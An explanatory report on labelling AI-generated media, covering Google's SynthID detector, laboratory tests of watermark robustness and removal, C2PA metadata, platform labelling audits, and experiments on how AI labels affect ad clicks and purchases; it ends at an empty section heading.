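In October 2026 Google opened a website where anyone can check images, videos and audio for SynthID. Kohli (2026) presented it in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* as a way to find content from Google and its industry partners. The site covers Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, so a viewer who suspects that a file is AI-generated no longer has to guess which of the four made it. Viewers clearly benefit from this cooperation between competing companies.

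Google describes the site's limits more carefully than some sellers of trust do. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that Google warns users on the site that it "is not a general AI detector" and that a negative result does not entirely rule out AI. This is more accurate than the advice on Google's help page for Gemini. Google also acknowledges on the site that, very rarely, an unmarked file may test positive.

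Access to the public tool comes with conditions. Users must sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account, and *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports Google's confirmation that there were no alternatives. Google deletes uploads after the check but keeps a signature of each file for 24 hours. It also sets daily limits and forbids bulk checks by software.

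Restricting checks makes sense for security, because an attacker with unlimited access could keep altering a marked picture until the detector stopped recognising it. But the restrictions also hinder newsrooms with thousands of pictures to check and anyone who wants to measure how often the detector fails. If the detector missed 5% of edited pictures that carry the mark, a researcher would need to check about 1,800 of them to estimate that rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. At ten checks a day, roughly the limit for videos in Gemini, this would take six months. Rijo found no accuracy rates in the site's published documents, so outsiders must rely mainly on tests that Google chose to run or permit. OpenAI has gone further in one respect by letting developers build its own checker into their software.

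Few people seem to check for the mark. Google reports about a million verification requests a day, while its total of marked items grew by roughly 80 billion in 141 days between May and October, or about 570 million a day. That is about one check for every 570 new marked items, and some of those checks must have been of unmarked files or of the same popular picture. The ratio understates the detector's value, because a newsroom that checks a picture before publishing it can inform millions of readers. But most viewers will learn of the mark only if a platform or browser checks for it automatically.

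## Laboratory tests of how well each kind of mark survives

Google's documents for its public SynthID detector give no accuracy rates, so the best evidence on how well watermarks survive comes from laboratory tests. Researchers watermark a set of pictures, alter them, and count how many watermarks a detector still finds. Some tests imitate ordinary handling, such as compression and cropping, while others imitate deliberate attempts to remove the watermark. A watermark can do very well in one kind of test and badly in the other.

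### Detection rates and false alarms

A detector gives each picture a score and reports a mark if the score passes a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of marked pictures in which it reports a mark, and the false positive rate is the share of unmarked pictures in which it does so. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so a true positive rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

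A detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% wrongly flags about 1,000 of every million unmarked pictures. Suppose a site has one million unmarked pictures and 10,000 marked ones, and the detector finds 99.72% of the marked ones. It correctly flags 9,972 pictures, so about 91% of its flags are correct. If the site had only 1,000 marked pictures, about half of the flags would be wrong. A platform that labels posts automatically has a commercial reason to want a much lower false positive rate, because each false alarm puts an AI label on a genuine creator's work.

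A detector can also return no verdict when the evidence is unclear. Gowal and colleagues use this option for pictures, comparing each picture's score with the scores of known marked and unmarked ones. This limits both false alarms and missed marks, but leaves some pictures unclassified. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, propose a similar system for text, with "inconclusive" as a possible result.

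### Google's test of SynthID

Google wanted a single watermark for everything its image generators produce, and it needed that watermark to resist attack and add only a few percent to the time needed to make a picture. The best-known result in the October 2025 paper by Gowal and colleagues is for SynthID-O, a variant Google offers to partner companies, so it may not apply exactly to the version in Google's own products.

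The researchers marked 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection, and applied 30 common changes, including compression, noise, color filters, overlaid text, changes of position or shape, and combinations of these. With each change at its most severe setting, SynthID-O's detector found 99.72% of the marks at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The next best method, Meta's Watermark Anything, detected 83.37%. When the strength of the changes was random, the figures were 99.98% and 90.62%.

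SynthID-O's advantage was largest when the researchers combined several severe changes. It scored 98%, while Watermark Anything scored 56%. But Watermark Anything and an older method, StegaStamp, both scored 100% against severe noise, just ahead of SynthID-O's 99.96%.

"Worst-case" here means the strongest setting of an ordinary edit, and the paper's main results don't include detection rates for deliberate removal. The comparison may also be biased toward SynthID, because Google chose the 30 changes and trained its watermark to withstand a wide range of edits, but tested the rival methods as released.

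Reading the payload is harder than detecting the watermark. Under the severe changes, the decoder read 98.07% of SynthID-O's bits correctly, so on average two to three of the 136 bits were wrong. One wrong bit could point to the wrong customer or record, so a provider that wants to trace pictures must use some of the bits to correct errors.

### Picture quality as the commercial constraint

Providers don't simply choose the most robust watermark because it can visibly degrade the picture. *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026), an independent comparison of 32 watermarks, found that StegaStamp was the most robust of those that software adds to finished pictures, but that it greatly reduced visual quality. In Google's study, which collected 10,000 human ratings per method, StegaStamp caused the most visible flaws and SynthID-O the fewest.

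During development, members of Google's team compared marked and unmarked copies side by side and tried to pick out the marked one. The goal was for them to do no better than chance. This standard is stricter than the one customers apply, since customers never see the unmarked copy, and it limits how strong the watermark can be. Lee and Cho (2026), in *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing*, strengthened two other watermarks and found that both became easier to detect after AI editing, but the pictures differed more from their originals.

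Increasing a watermark's capacity makes the same two goals harder to achieve. In the WARP tests, a watermark with a 1,024-bit payload was no more robust than some with much smaller payloads, because each extra bit also needs protection.

Gowal and colleagues found logos, pixel art and black-and-white images especially hard to watermark, and note that leaving some content unmarked can greatly improve the trade-off for everything else. Leaving such content unmarked is sensible if the aim is to catch realistic fakes, but it also means that some of the graphics businesses commonly order may have no watermark.

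Google's commercial needs also affected how it adds SynthID. It adds the watermark to the finished picture, so that one watermark works with every model and other companies can use it without changing theirs. Some other methods build the watermark into the random noise from which an image model starts. Abud and colleagues found that watermarks built in during generation were much harder to remove by redrawing the picture, so the design that made SynthID easy to share with OpenAI and Nvidia has probably made it easier to remove. Outsiders can't confirm this in the same benchmark because Google hasn't released SynthID's detection code.

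### Ordinary handling and AI editing

WARP tested 34 kinds of image handling and watermark removal on 2,000 source pictures, producing more than 2.8 million altered images. No watermark survived all 34. Many newer ones tolerated moderate compression, blur, brightness changes and small crops, but rotating the picture by anything other than a right angle defeated many of them because their detectors look for the pattern in a particular position. Watermarks with a built-in way to realign the picture did better.

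WARP's target false positive rate was 0.01%, a tenth of Google's. The researchers calculated the threshold for that rate by assuming that the bits a detector reads from an unmarked picture behave like coin flips. Gowal and colleagues warn that real bits often don't, so the actual false positive rate may be higher.

A picture may also collect several watermarks as it passes through different companies' tools. Abud and colleagues found that a second watermark usually left the first one readable, unless both used the same method and the same secret key, in which case the second usually overwrote the first. Overwriting could become a problem as more companies adopt the same technology, though SynthID may handle it better than the methods tested.

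Lee and Cho studied AI editing, in which a user asks for a change, such as a new background, and a model redraws much of the picture. They tested eight watermarks designed for image generators with five AI editors, at a false positive rate of about 1%. After one edit, detectors found at least 98.6% of the marks for seven of the eight methods. For Tree-Ring, an early method, they found 63–80%, depending on the editor. Further changes such as compression or blur reduced detection to 36–47% for Tree-Ring and 80–93% for two other methods. These changes did not include cropping or rotation, so the results may be too favorable.

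High detection rates can hide damage. Lee and Cho also measured how far apart a detector's scores for marked and unmarked pictures were:

d′ = (μ₁ − μ₀) / √(½(σ₁² + σ₀²))

Here μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for marked pictures, and μ₀ and σ₀ are those for unmarked ones. For the six methods where this measure was informative, one edit left only 56–70% of the original separation, although detection usually stayed close to 100%. After five successive edits, detectors still found every mark from five of the methods, but the separation had shrunk for four of those five. Tree-Ring's detection rate had fallen from 98% to 6%. A provider could therefore truthfully advertise near-perfect detection after one edit, even though the watermark might not survive several more.

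Watermark detection can also work better in the laboratory than in the tools available to the public. In one study, Meta's Pixel Seal watermark survived a 10% crop in all 500 test images, but Meta's public detector failed on most of the pictures that Reuters cropped. The two tests used different crops and may have used different watermarks, but only Reuters tested what a viewer would experience.

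### Deliberate removal

Visible logos and C2PA metadata are easy to remove, so research on removal concentrates on invisible watermarks. In 2024 Zhao and colleagues proved that regeneration, in which a generative model redraws a picture, can remove any watermark that changes the picture only slightly. The same year, Zhang and colleagues showed that any watermark can be removed by an efficient attacker who can make small random changes and judge whether the result still looks good.

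These proofs have limits. Delbianco and colleagues point out that Zhang's result rules out a universal guarantee against such attackers but doesn't make every watermark useless. Zhao's proof doesn't cover watermarks that alter the whole picture from the start, and the WARP results suggest that this exception matters in practice. Regeneration destroyed most watermarks added to finished pictures, while two built in during generation, Gaussian Shading and MaXsive, held up much better.

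Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026), in *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, argue that a forger also needs the result to pass as an ordinary picture. They tested six removal methods available to attackers who have image-generation software but not the watermark's secret key. For each method, they trained a detector to recognise the traces that removal leaves. The detectors caught at least 99% of the altered pictures at a target false positive rate of 1%. In a separate test of five methods, only one of 750 pictures lost its watermark, stayed close to the original and escaped detection.

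This is encouraging, but the detectors were trained on examples of the same removal methods they were tested on, so they might miss a new method. For one removal method, attackers who could adjust their pictures against a known detector evaded it 99.97% of the time, although a newly trained detector then recognised the results. Goonatilake and Ateniese also show that, in theory, removal need not leave traces. At a false positive rate of 1%, a platform would wrongly flag 10,000 of every million pictures from which no mark had been removed.

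There is little outside evidence on SynthID. *MarkNull* (2026) tested it on 20 images and found that it withstood one removal method but failed against more advanced ones. Twenty images are too few to estimate reliably how often removal succeeds, but the result agrees with Gowal and colleagues, who consider perfect security impossible and aim to make attacks difficult and expensive. This deters casual users only until someone offers an effective removal method as a cheap service, as happened with the Sora logo.

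### Recovering lost metadata

If a file carries both a watermark and a C2PA record, a lost record can be restored as long as the watermark points to a copy stored online. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) argues that the two marks are most useful when they reinforce this connection rather than repeat the same claim.

If the watermark is gone too, a fingerprint may help. This is a short code that software computes from the picture's general appearance and looks up in a database, so only the picture has to survive. Different pictures can match by mistake, and Gowal and colleagues note that this becomes more common as the database grows. Storage also costs money, so providers may delete fingerprints after a while. Fingerprints also help against forgery, because a checker can require a picture with a valid watermark to match one the provider made.

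Young and colleagues examined 60 possible combinations of results from C2PA, watermark and fingerprint checks. Only 20 justified high confidence. In those 20, either the file still has a valid C2PA record that matches it, or its watermark leads to a stored record whose hash matches the file.

The match is a demanding condition because a screenshot or compressed copy has a different hash from the original. The watermark may therefore lead to the right record without proving that the picture is unaltered. Young and colleagues recommend that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results, and that investigators have access to the rest. Hiding weaker results from the public would protect people from trusting weak evidence, but it would leave viewers with no information about many of the copies they see. A clearly worded weaker result, such as "an earlier version of this picture came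 from an AI tool", would be more useful to them.

According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), C2PA's hash check ignores any part of the file in an "exclusion range", so someone could change those parts without causing the check to fail.

### When the marks disagree

Two valid marks can also contradict each other. For *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) made 500 AI images and added the Pixel Seal watermark. They signed one copy of each with a C2PA record that disclosed AI use, and another with a record that mentioned only an edit in photo software. Both records were valid because the standard doesn't require signers to disclose AI.

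The researchers uploaded an example with the misleading record to the public Content Credentials checker, which presented the AI image as human-edited because it did not check for a watermark. The checker warned that it didn't recognise the signer, since the researchers had issued their own certificate. A certificate from a trusted company would have avoided that warning.

Nemecek and colleagues propose that checkers read both marks and compare them:

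| Valid C2PA record? | AI watermark? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No evidence from either mark |
| No | Yes | Evidence of AI, but no record to confirm it |
| Yes | No | The record is the only evidence |
| Yes, and it discloses AI | Yes | The marks agree that AI was involved |
| Yes, but it doesn't mention AI | Yes | The marks contradict each other |

This rule sorted all 3,500 test images correctly, including copies the researchers had compressed, cropped by 10% or put through a simulated screenshot. Much of the perfect score came from the strength of the watermark. The detector needed to read 75% of the watermark's 256 bits correctly, and it read at least 90% even in the worst cropped image. An unmarked image would score about 50% by chance. The researchers did not test genuine photographs with valid records, so the result doesn't show how often the rule would wrongly cast doubt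 on a photographer's work.

A contradiction between the watermark and the record doesn't prove dishonesty either. A photographer might retouch a real picture with Google's AI, which adds a SynthID watermark, and then save it in a program that records only its own edits. The rule also fails if someone removes the watermark before signing, because the checker then has only the misleading record.

Nemecek and colleagues knew of no deployed system that compared the two marks when they wrote their paper. OpenAI's checker now reads both C2PA and SynthID. OpenAI's *Content provenance* shows that the developer version gives a separate result for each, so developers can compare them and decide what to do when they disagree.

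Nemecek and colleagues also suggest that editing software check for a watermark before signing a new record. This would prevent many contradictions, but software companies would need access to their rivals' detectors and would have to add an AI disclosure that some paying customers don't want. Few companies are likely to do this unless the standard requires it.

### Survival by type of handling

These studies did not measure how often C2PA metadata survives, so the C2PA entries below are based mainly on how the hash works and on OpenAI's account of what breaks metadata. "Untested" means that the studies report no survival rate.

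| Handling | Visible mark | Invisible watermark | C2PA metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | Untested | Many newer marks survive moderate compression | Record may disappear or no longer match; rate untested |
| Cropping | Untested | Many newer marks survive small crops | Old record no longer matches; rate untested |
| Resizing | Untested | Pixel Seal survived cropping and resizing together in all 500 images | Record may disappear or no longer match; rate untested |
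| Rotation | Untested | Many marks fail unless the detector can realign the picture | Untested |
| Screenshot | Untested, but a mark inside the frame stays visible | Pixel Seal survived a simulated screenshot in all 500 images; real screenshots untested | Record is lost; rate untested |
| One AI edit | Untested | At least 98.6% detection for seven of eight methods, 63–80% for Tree-Ring | Untested |
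| Deliberate removal | Easy with free tools; rate untested | Regeneration defeats most marks added to finished pictures; some built in during generation hold up much better | Anyone can delete the record; rate untested |

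## Audits of social platforms: whether marks reach viewers

Even if a mark survives every laboratory test, most viewers learn nothing from it unless a social network reads it and shows a platform label. Outsiders can test this cheaply by making a picture or video with AI, posting it, and checking what other users see. Journalists and researchers ran at least four such tests between October 2025 and September 2026. The later results were better, but no network labelled everything.

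### The first upload tests

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) found that only YouTube gave viewers any notice that a test video was altered or synthetic. In October 2025, reporters made the video with Sora, confirmed that the file contained C2PA metadata naming OpenAI and generative AI, and posted it on eight networks with the default settings. YouTube's notice, "Altered or synthetic content", appeared inside the expanded description and didn't mention AI. All eight networks stripped the metadata, so viewers who saved the clip couldn't use it to check the video's origin.

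A test with one video can't give a failure rate. It also tested Meta and Pinterest on video, although they had committed only to labeling AI images. TikTok and LinkedIn had said in 2024 that they would use C2PA metadata to label AI video.

Indicator published a much larger test the same month. Over three weeks it put 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them (33%). Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos from its own in-app tool, while Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and told Indicator that labelling would improve with time.

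### Why the same picture gets a label on one site only

In March 2026 Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half, and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%, and was the only network that had not improved since October.

The result for each file depended on which company's tool made it, which network it was uploaded to, and which device uploaded it. The device may matter because some phones and apps convert files before uploading them and lose the metadata.

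IPTC traced many of the failures to differences in metadata formats. Google and OpenAI recorded AI use in C2PA metadata. Meta's generator did not appear to do so, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, and instead used IPTC's older, simpler photo metadata. LinkedIn read C2PA metadata but not IPTC's, so it labelled everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta. Pinterest read both formats but could not interpret Google's more complex version of C2PA, so it labelled OpenAI's and Meta's files but not Google's. This would explain why both networks scored 67%, if each company's tools supplied about a third of the files. Instagram seemed to read only the IPTC field, and labelled only some of Meta's own images.

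IPTC recommends that generators write the notice in both formats. The change would be small, but Meta has little commercial reason to make it because the people who miss the label are using LinkedIn or TikTok.

### Results after the European rules took effect

*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent upload test. On 21 September 2026, seven weeks after the European Union's marking rules began to apply, the researchers used ten popular AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. Fifteen of the files had machine-readable marks. The researchers posted the files from new accounts, with only the eight videos going to YouTube. When they checked 24 hours later, 36 of the 59 uploads (61%) had a label.

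| Network | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% (14 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8) |

The two tests used different mixes of tools, so the columns are not strictly comparable. Counting only the September files made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools makes the comparison fairer but leaves very few files. Instagram labelled five of five, X four of five, TikTok three of five, and YouTube one of two. Instagram's improvement is too large to be an accident of sampling. The platform probably began to read C2PA metadata. It must also use other evidence, because it labelled an image from the company Luma that had only a visible mark.

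Other results are hard to explain. TikTok labelled both files from Google's Gemini but neither of the two from OpenAI, though all four had valid C2PA metadata. YouTube did not label the OpenAI video, although in March it had recognised all of OpenAI's content. Gemini was the only tool whose output every network labelled every time.

Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded their posts where the networks allowed it. Most of the original metadata was gone, but Google's and OpenAI's checkers could still detect their companies' marks. This is evidence from outside the laboratory that an invisible watermark can survive an upload. TikTok was the only network that consistently wrote its own label into the downloaded file as C2PA metadata, which the next network could read.

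These uploads kept every mark in place. To see what happens to ordinary posts, the researchers collected 10,722 of them in late August by searching for words such as "war", "police" and "trump", and for a few AI terms. They examined 500 closely. Searches for the politically or socially sensitive words produced 43 deepfakes, defined as realistic AI or otherwise manipulated content that could pass as genuine. Only 14 of the 43 (33%) had a platform label. With so few cases, the true share could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower, and the researchers may have missed the most convincing fakes. The median deepfake in the whole sample had 160,000 views.

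Visible marks added little disclosure beyond platform labels and captions. Of 141 AI-generated or computer-rendered posts, 31 had a logo or written notice in the picture, and on 14 of these the only mark was the small Gemini sparkle. Twenty-five of the 31 also had a platform label or mentioned AI in the caption, so the visible mark was the only disclosure on six posts, about 4% of the total.

Viewers may not see a label even when a platform applies one. TikTok and X showed all their labels directly with the post, but Instagram did so for only 60% of its labels and YouTube for 82%. The rest appeared in the description, one or two taps away. If Instagram's 60% also applied to the uploaded test files, only about half of those files would have had a label displayed directly with the post.

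### What billions of labels leave out

TikTok (2025) announced in November that its efforts had helped label more than 1.3 billion videos. By July 2026 its total had passed 3 billion pieces of content. These totals don't contradict the 17-file test, because they count only the content TikTok labeled. Calculating a success rate would also require the amount of AI content it missed.

The number of labelled videos can grow while labelling gets worse. Suppose people had posted 2.6 billion AI videos by November and 9 billion by July (both figures are invented). TikTok would then have labelled half of them by November but only a third by July, and the number without a label would have risen from 1.3 billion to 6 billion.

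Estimating how often platforms miss videos that need a label requires checking unlabelled videos. Kuipers (2025) did this for TikTok and YouTube Shorts in *Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. Kuipers gathered 12,315 videos with AI-related hashtags and coded a sample of 616 against each platform's own rules. Of the 154 unlabelled TikTok videos in the sample, 74 should have had a label. Kuipers reports that 67% of the TikTok videos that needed a label had one. However, half of the sample was labelled, compared with 37% of all the TikTok videos collected. Correcting for this lowers the figure to about 54%.

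*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), a report by the research group AI Forensics, found a similar gap. In two collections of TikTok posts, 58% and 41% of the AI content had no label, even though TikTok was labelling a very large number of videos.

TikTok's total also includes labels that creators add themselves. Creators had applied 96% of TikTok's labels in the Delft data and 37% in the sample that Rijsbosch and colleagues collected in August 2026. The samples differ, but a change this large suggests that TikTok now detects much more AI content itself.

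Unlike TikTok's figures, Meta's include how often users interacted with the AI label. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025), Instagram displayed the label more than a trillion times over 29 days in October 2024. Users tapped or otherwise interacted with it about 60 million times, or once for every 17,000 displays. Neither figure shows how many people noticed the label, because people can notice it without tapping it and Meta counts a "view" whenever it appears on a screen.

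### How photographers changed Meta's label

In February 2024 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, recommended that Meta label misleading altered media instead of removing it. That May, Meta began labelling posts "Made with AI" if the uploader declared AI use or the file contained a standard AI marker. Both image generators and editing programs such as Photoshop added those markers, so Meta could label a genuine photograph as made with AI because the photographer had used an AI tool to remove a speck of dust.

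Photographers objected loudly to the label. In Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, Meta acknowledges that the label surprised many creators whose edits were minor. In July 2024 Meta changed the wording to "AI info" but kept the same rule for when to apply it. PetaPixel complained in *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024) that this still punished people who retouched a photograph as much as people who generated a whole picture. In September, Meta moved the label for content that was only edited with AI into the post's menu, where viewers see it only if they look for it.

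The photographers were right that "Made with AI" was false for their edited pictures. Changing the label to "AI info" fixed that error, but it also removed an accurate label from generated pictures. The new label doesn't show whether AI made the picture or only adjusted the sky.

Meta could have satisfied both groups by using two labels, since IPTC's vocabulary has separate terms for generated and edited content. TikTok makes this distinction in some cases, although its phone app shows whether an item is "AI-generated" or "AI-modified" only after the user taps.

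Photographers who sell their work lose money if clients think AI made it, and Meta needs the pictures they post. Viewers had much less reason to complain about the weaker label, since few would know what information the old one had given them. The episode also gave photographers a reason to delete their metadata before posting, because they could avoid the label by removing their software's record of a small AI edit.

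### Do labelled videos get fewer views?

Creators and platforms may resist labels because they fear the disclosure penalty. Kuipers looked for signs of this by comparing the views, likes and comments of labelled and unlabelled videos, and shares on TikTok. The thesis used the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all the videos on a measure and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. It then expressed the size of each difference as

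r = Z / √N

where Z is the test's standardised result and N is the number of videos. By convention, an r below 0.1 is negligible and one between 0.1 and 0.3 is small.

The only difference to reach an r of 0.1 was in TikTok views, where labelled videos had the higher median (r = 0.11). Given the group sizes, a randomly chosen labelled video would have more views than a randomly chosen unlabelled one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Labelled videos had fewer likes per view on both networks, but those differences were negligible.

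The TikTok comparison does not show that labels attract viewers, because it used only labels that creators had chosen to add. Creators who follow the rules may also be more experienced, have more followers or make more striking videos, and TikTok's recommendation system may have favored their videos for other reasons. The unlabeled videos were an unusual comparison group too, since every video in the study had an AI hashtag. Viewers could often tell from the caption that AI was involved, so the study can't show what happens when a creator completely hides the use of AI.

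The YouTube results are even less informative about how viewers react to labels. Fewer than 1% of the labelled Shorts displayed the label in the player, and YouTube doesn't reveal when it added a label, so some videos may have received most of their views before they were labelled. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* found no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI content on TikTok. Neither study gives a platform much reason to fear that labels will reduce views. However, only an experiment that assigns labels at random can separate the effect of a label from the effect of the kind of creator who uses one.

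### Why platforms miss marks they could read

Networks strip metadata partly to protect privacy, and with good reason, since a photograph's metadata can reveal where someone lives. But privacy can't account for a missing label, because a network can read the AI notice before it deletes the rest. TikTok writes a new record into downloads, which shows that a network can also pass the notice on without the private details.

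Engineering is a more serious obstacle. C2PA exists in several versions, companies use it differently, and a network has to read it in billions of files. Still, Pinterest, a much smaller company than Meta, did far better than Instagram in March 2026. It is hard to see why Google and Meta would struggle to recognise content from their own tools. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms have the talent to implement C2PA immediately and "simply need the will to prioritize it". Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, said many platforms already read the metadata but sometimes use it only internally. Platforms that keep it internal have done much of the technical work but chosen not to show users the result.

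Fear of false labels has better support, because Meta's experience in 2024 shows the harm they can do. They are also common. Kuipers judged that 105 of 154 labelled YouTube Shorts did not need a label under YouTube's rules, nearly always because the video was obviously unrealistic. Most of those videos did involve AI, so the labels broke YouTube's rules more often than they misled anyone. Labelling human work as AI would be worse, and *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of 40 platforms' policies, found that only Pinterest and Vimeo let creators appeal such labels.

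Although this fear justifies caution with small edits and with detection software that guesses from a picture's appearance, it is a poor reason to ignore a valid record that a file is entirely AI-generated. Many of the test uploads contained such a record.

It is plausible that platforms leave AI videos unlabelled to protect revenue, but the evidence is mostly indirect. Tubefilter (2026) argues that TikTok's efforts to teach users about AI may achieve little while the app makes AI videos easy and profitable to post. That gives TikTok a reason to want AI videos, but not necessarily a reason to leave them unlabelled. YouTube lets labelled videos keep their advertising income, so it can profit from AI content while labelling it.

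Labels could cost a platform money most directly in advertising, because advertisers are its customers. Meta says its policy is to put "AI info" on ad images that AI created or significantly edited, including images made with other companies' tools. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a check of Facebook and Instagram ads from 509 brands by Resemble AI, which sells detection software. Resemble AI flagged 3,379 files as containing AI media, and only two of them disclosed it. A detection company benefits from alarming results, and a count of files may miss labels that Meta displays beside an ad. But even if half the flags were wrong, only about 0.1% of the remaining files would have disclosed AI use, so advertisers evidently don't volunteer the information.

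The evidence most strongly suggests that labels are missing because platforms give them low priority. Hany Farid drew the same conclusion from Indicator's first audit, saying that disclosure "is not the highest priority for platforms". A network earns almost nothing by recognising a rival's mark, and users can't see which labels are missing. Instagram's improvement between March and September 2026 also fits this explanation, because it came as the European rules took effect and after two embarrassing audits. Nobody outside Meta can say whether the rules or the audits mattered more.

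The largest platforms have so far tightened their disclosure rules, although the economic theory predicted that platforms would relax them as AI content became more valuable to them. In May 2026, YouTube began to automatically label realistic AI videos that had not been disclosed. Instagram introduced an optional label for AI creators the same month and said the label would not affect their reach. MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label* reports that Instagram has since told accounts built around an AI-generated person to label their profiles or stop being recommended.

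On 2 December Instagram extended the threat to individual posts. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, reports that Instagram will stop recommending users who fail to label realistic AI images and videos. Instagram admits that its systems will make mistakes and offers a review. Meta had previously required creators to label realistic video and audio, but not images.

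Such a penalty can give creators a reason to disclose AI use. In an invented example, if Instagram caught 30% of unlabelled AI posts and cut the views of each caught post by 80%, creators who hid AI use would lose 24% of their views on average. Those who expected to lose less than that by adding a label would do better to add one. The detection rate matters as much as the penalty, and creators can lower their chance of being caught by removing the marks before posting. A harsher penalty therefore also gives those who still want to hide AI use more reason to remove the marks.

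## Experiments on viewers and buyers: what an AI label costs

Whether Instagram's threat persuades creators to disclose AI use depends on how large the penalty for disclosing is. Randomised experiments can measure that penalty more reliably than platform data can. Their results range from a severe loss of engagement to no loss, and much of the variation comes from differences in what the researchers measured and what they compared the label with.

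### Clicks on advertisements

Ads that disclosed AI use had an estimated click rate 31.5% lower than that of human-made ads in a study by researchers at New York University and Emory University. The study compared human-made ads with ads that AI had modified or created from scratch, both in a laboratory and on Google's display network, which places ads on websites and apps. Dataïads' *AI Advertising Effectiveness 2025*, a post by a company that sells AI advertising tools, gives the field results, based on 105,999 ad views and 4,026 clicks. The click rate was 3.73% for human-made ads, 4.44% for fully AI-made ads, and an estimated 2.56% for ads that disclosed AI use.

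NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* presents the 31.5% fall as the effect of telling people about AI, but The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* explains that the comparison is with unlabelled human-made ads, so the pictures differed as well as the labels. An advertiser who already has an AI-made ad needs to know how it would do without the label. The rate for labelled ads is 42% lower than the 4.44% for unlabelled AI-made ads. This estimate is rough, because some of the labelled ads were human designs modified by AI, and modified ads did no better than human-made ones even without a label. The abstract reproduced in Compass Lexecon's *The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (2025) gives the fall as "up to" 31.5%, which suggests that other estimates were smaller.

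Even so, advertisers have a strong incentive to hide AI use. On these figures, an advertiser who switches from human-made to AI-made pictures gets about a fifth more clicks if the pictures are unlabeled, and almost a third fewer if they are labeled.

Viewers may also penalise unlabelled content that they recognise as AI-made. *AI in disguise* analyses more than 16 billion ad views and finds that AI-made images attract more clicks than human-made ones only if they don't look like AI. The study did not assign the images at random, but its result suggests that advertisers gain most from removing a mark when the picture is convincing, which is also when viewers most need it.

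MediaScience, a research company, showed 900 people in the United States video ads with one of four AI labels or none. TV Technology's *Study* reports that the labels made no significant difference to brand choice, liking for the ad or opinions of the brand. The company's chief executive concluded that advertisers need not fear the label, but MediaScience also developed an AI video platform, so it benefits from that conclusion. The test could easily have missed a modest penalty from the labels, because five equal groups would have had only 180 people each, enough for a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and 0.2 is conventionally a small effect.) The test also measured responses to an ad that people had agreed to watch, whereas a web user can ignore a banner.

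### Purchases

Purchases are better evidence of commercial harm than clicks. Choi, Ghose and colleagues, in *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, report a randomised experiment with 152,634 shoppers on a car-sales platform in Asia, which ran from November 2024 to August 2025. One group saw no summary of customer reviews. Each of the other six groups, with about 22,000 shoppers apiece, saw a different version of the summary:

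| Summary content | Label | Dealer appointments | Purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengths and weaknesses | None | 1,752 | 70 |
| Strengths and weaknesses | "Human Editor-Generated" | 1,709 | 97 |
| Strengths and weaknesses | "AI-Generated" | 2,164 | 38 |
| Strengths only | None | 1,934 | 85 |
| Strengths only | "Human Editor-Generated" | 1,905 | 110 |
| Strengths only | "AI-Generated" | 1,768 | 87 |

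When the summary included weaknesses, the AI label increased appointments by 24% and reduced purchases by 46%, from 70 to 38. These counts are small, but a gap that large would rarely arise by chance. Choi and colleagues suggest that shoppers found the AI summary more credible because they assumed it drew on many reviews. In their account, the strengths then made a car seem worth a visit, but the weaknesses seemed too serious to accept in a purchase of about $62,000. Consistent with this explanation, both effects were stronger for cars with more reviews.

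If the explanation is right, the platform lost sales because shoppers believed the summary, not because they distrusted AI. Some may have avoided a car they would have regretted buying. The result probably doesn't apply to pictures, since AI's ability to process thousands of reviews doesn't make a photograph more believable.

Choi and colleagues also say the AI label boosted purchases when the summary listed only strengths, but it produced just two more sales than the same summary without a label. The human label had the highest purchase count for both kinds of summary. The evidence for that advantage is less certain, but the advantage could explain why a seller might falsely claim that a person did the work.

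### Personal posts, news and arguments

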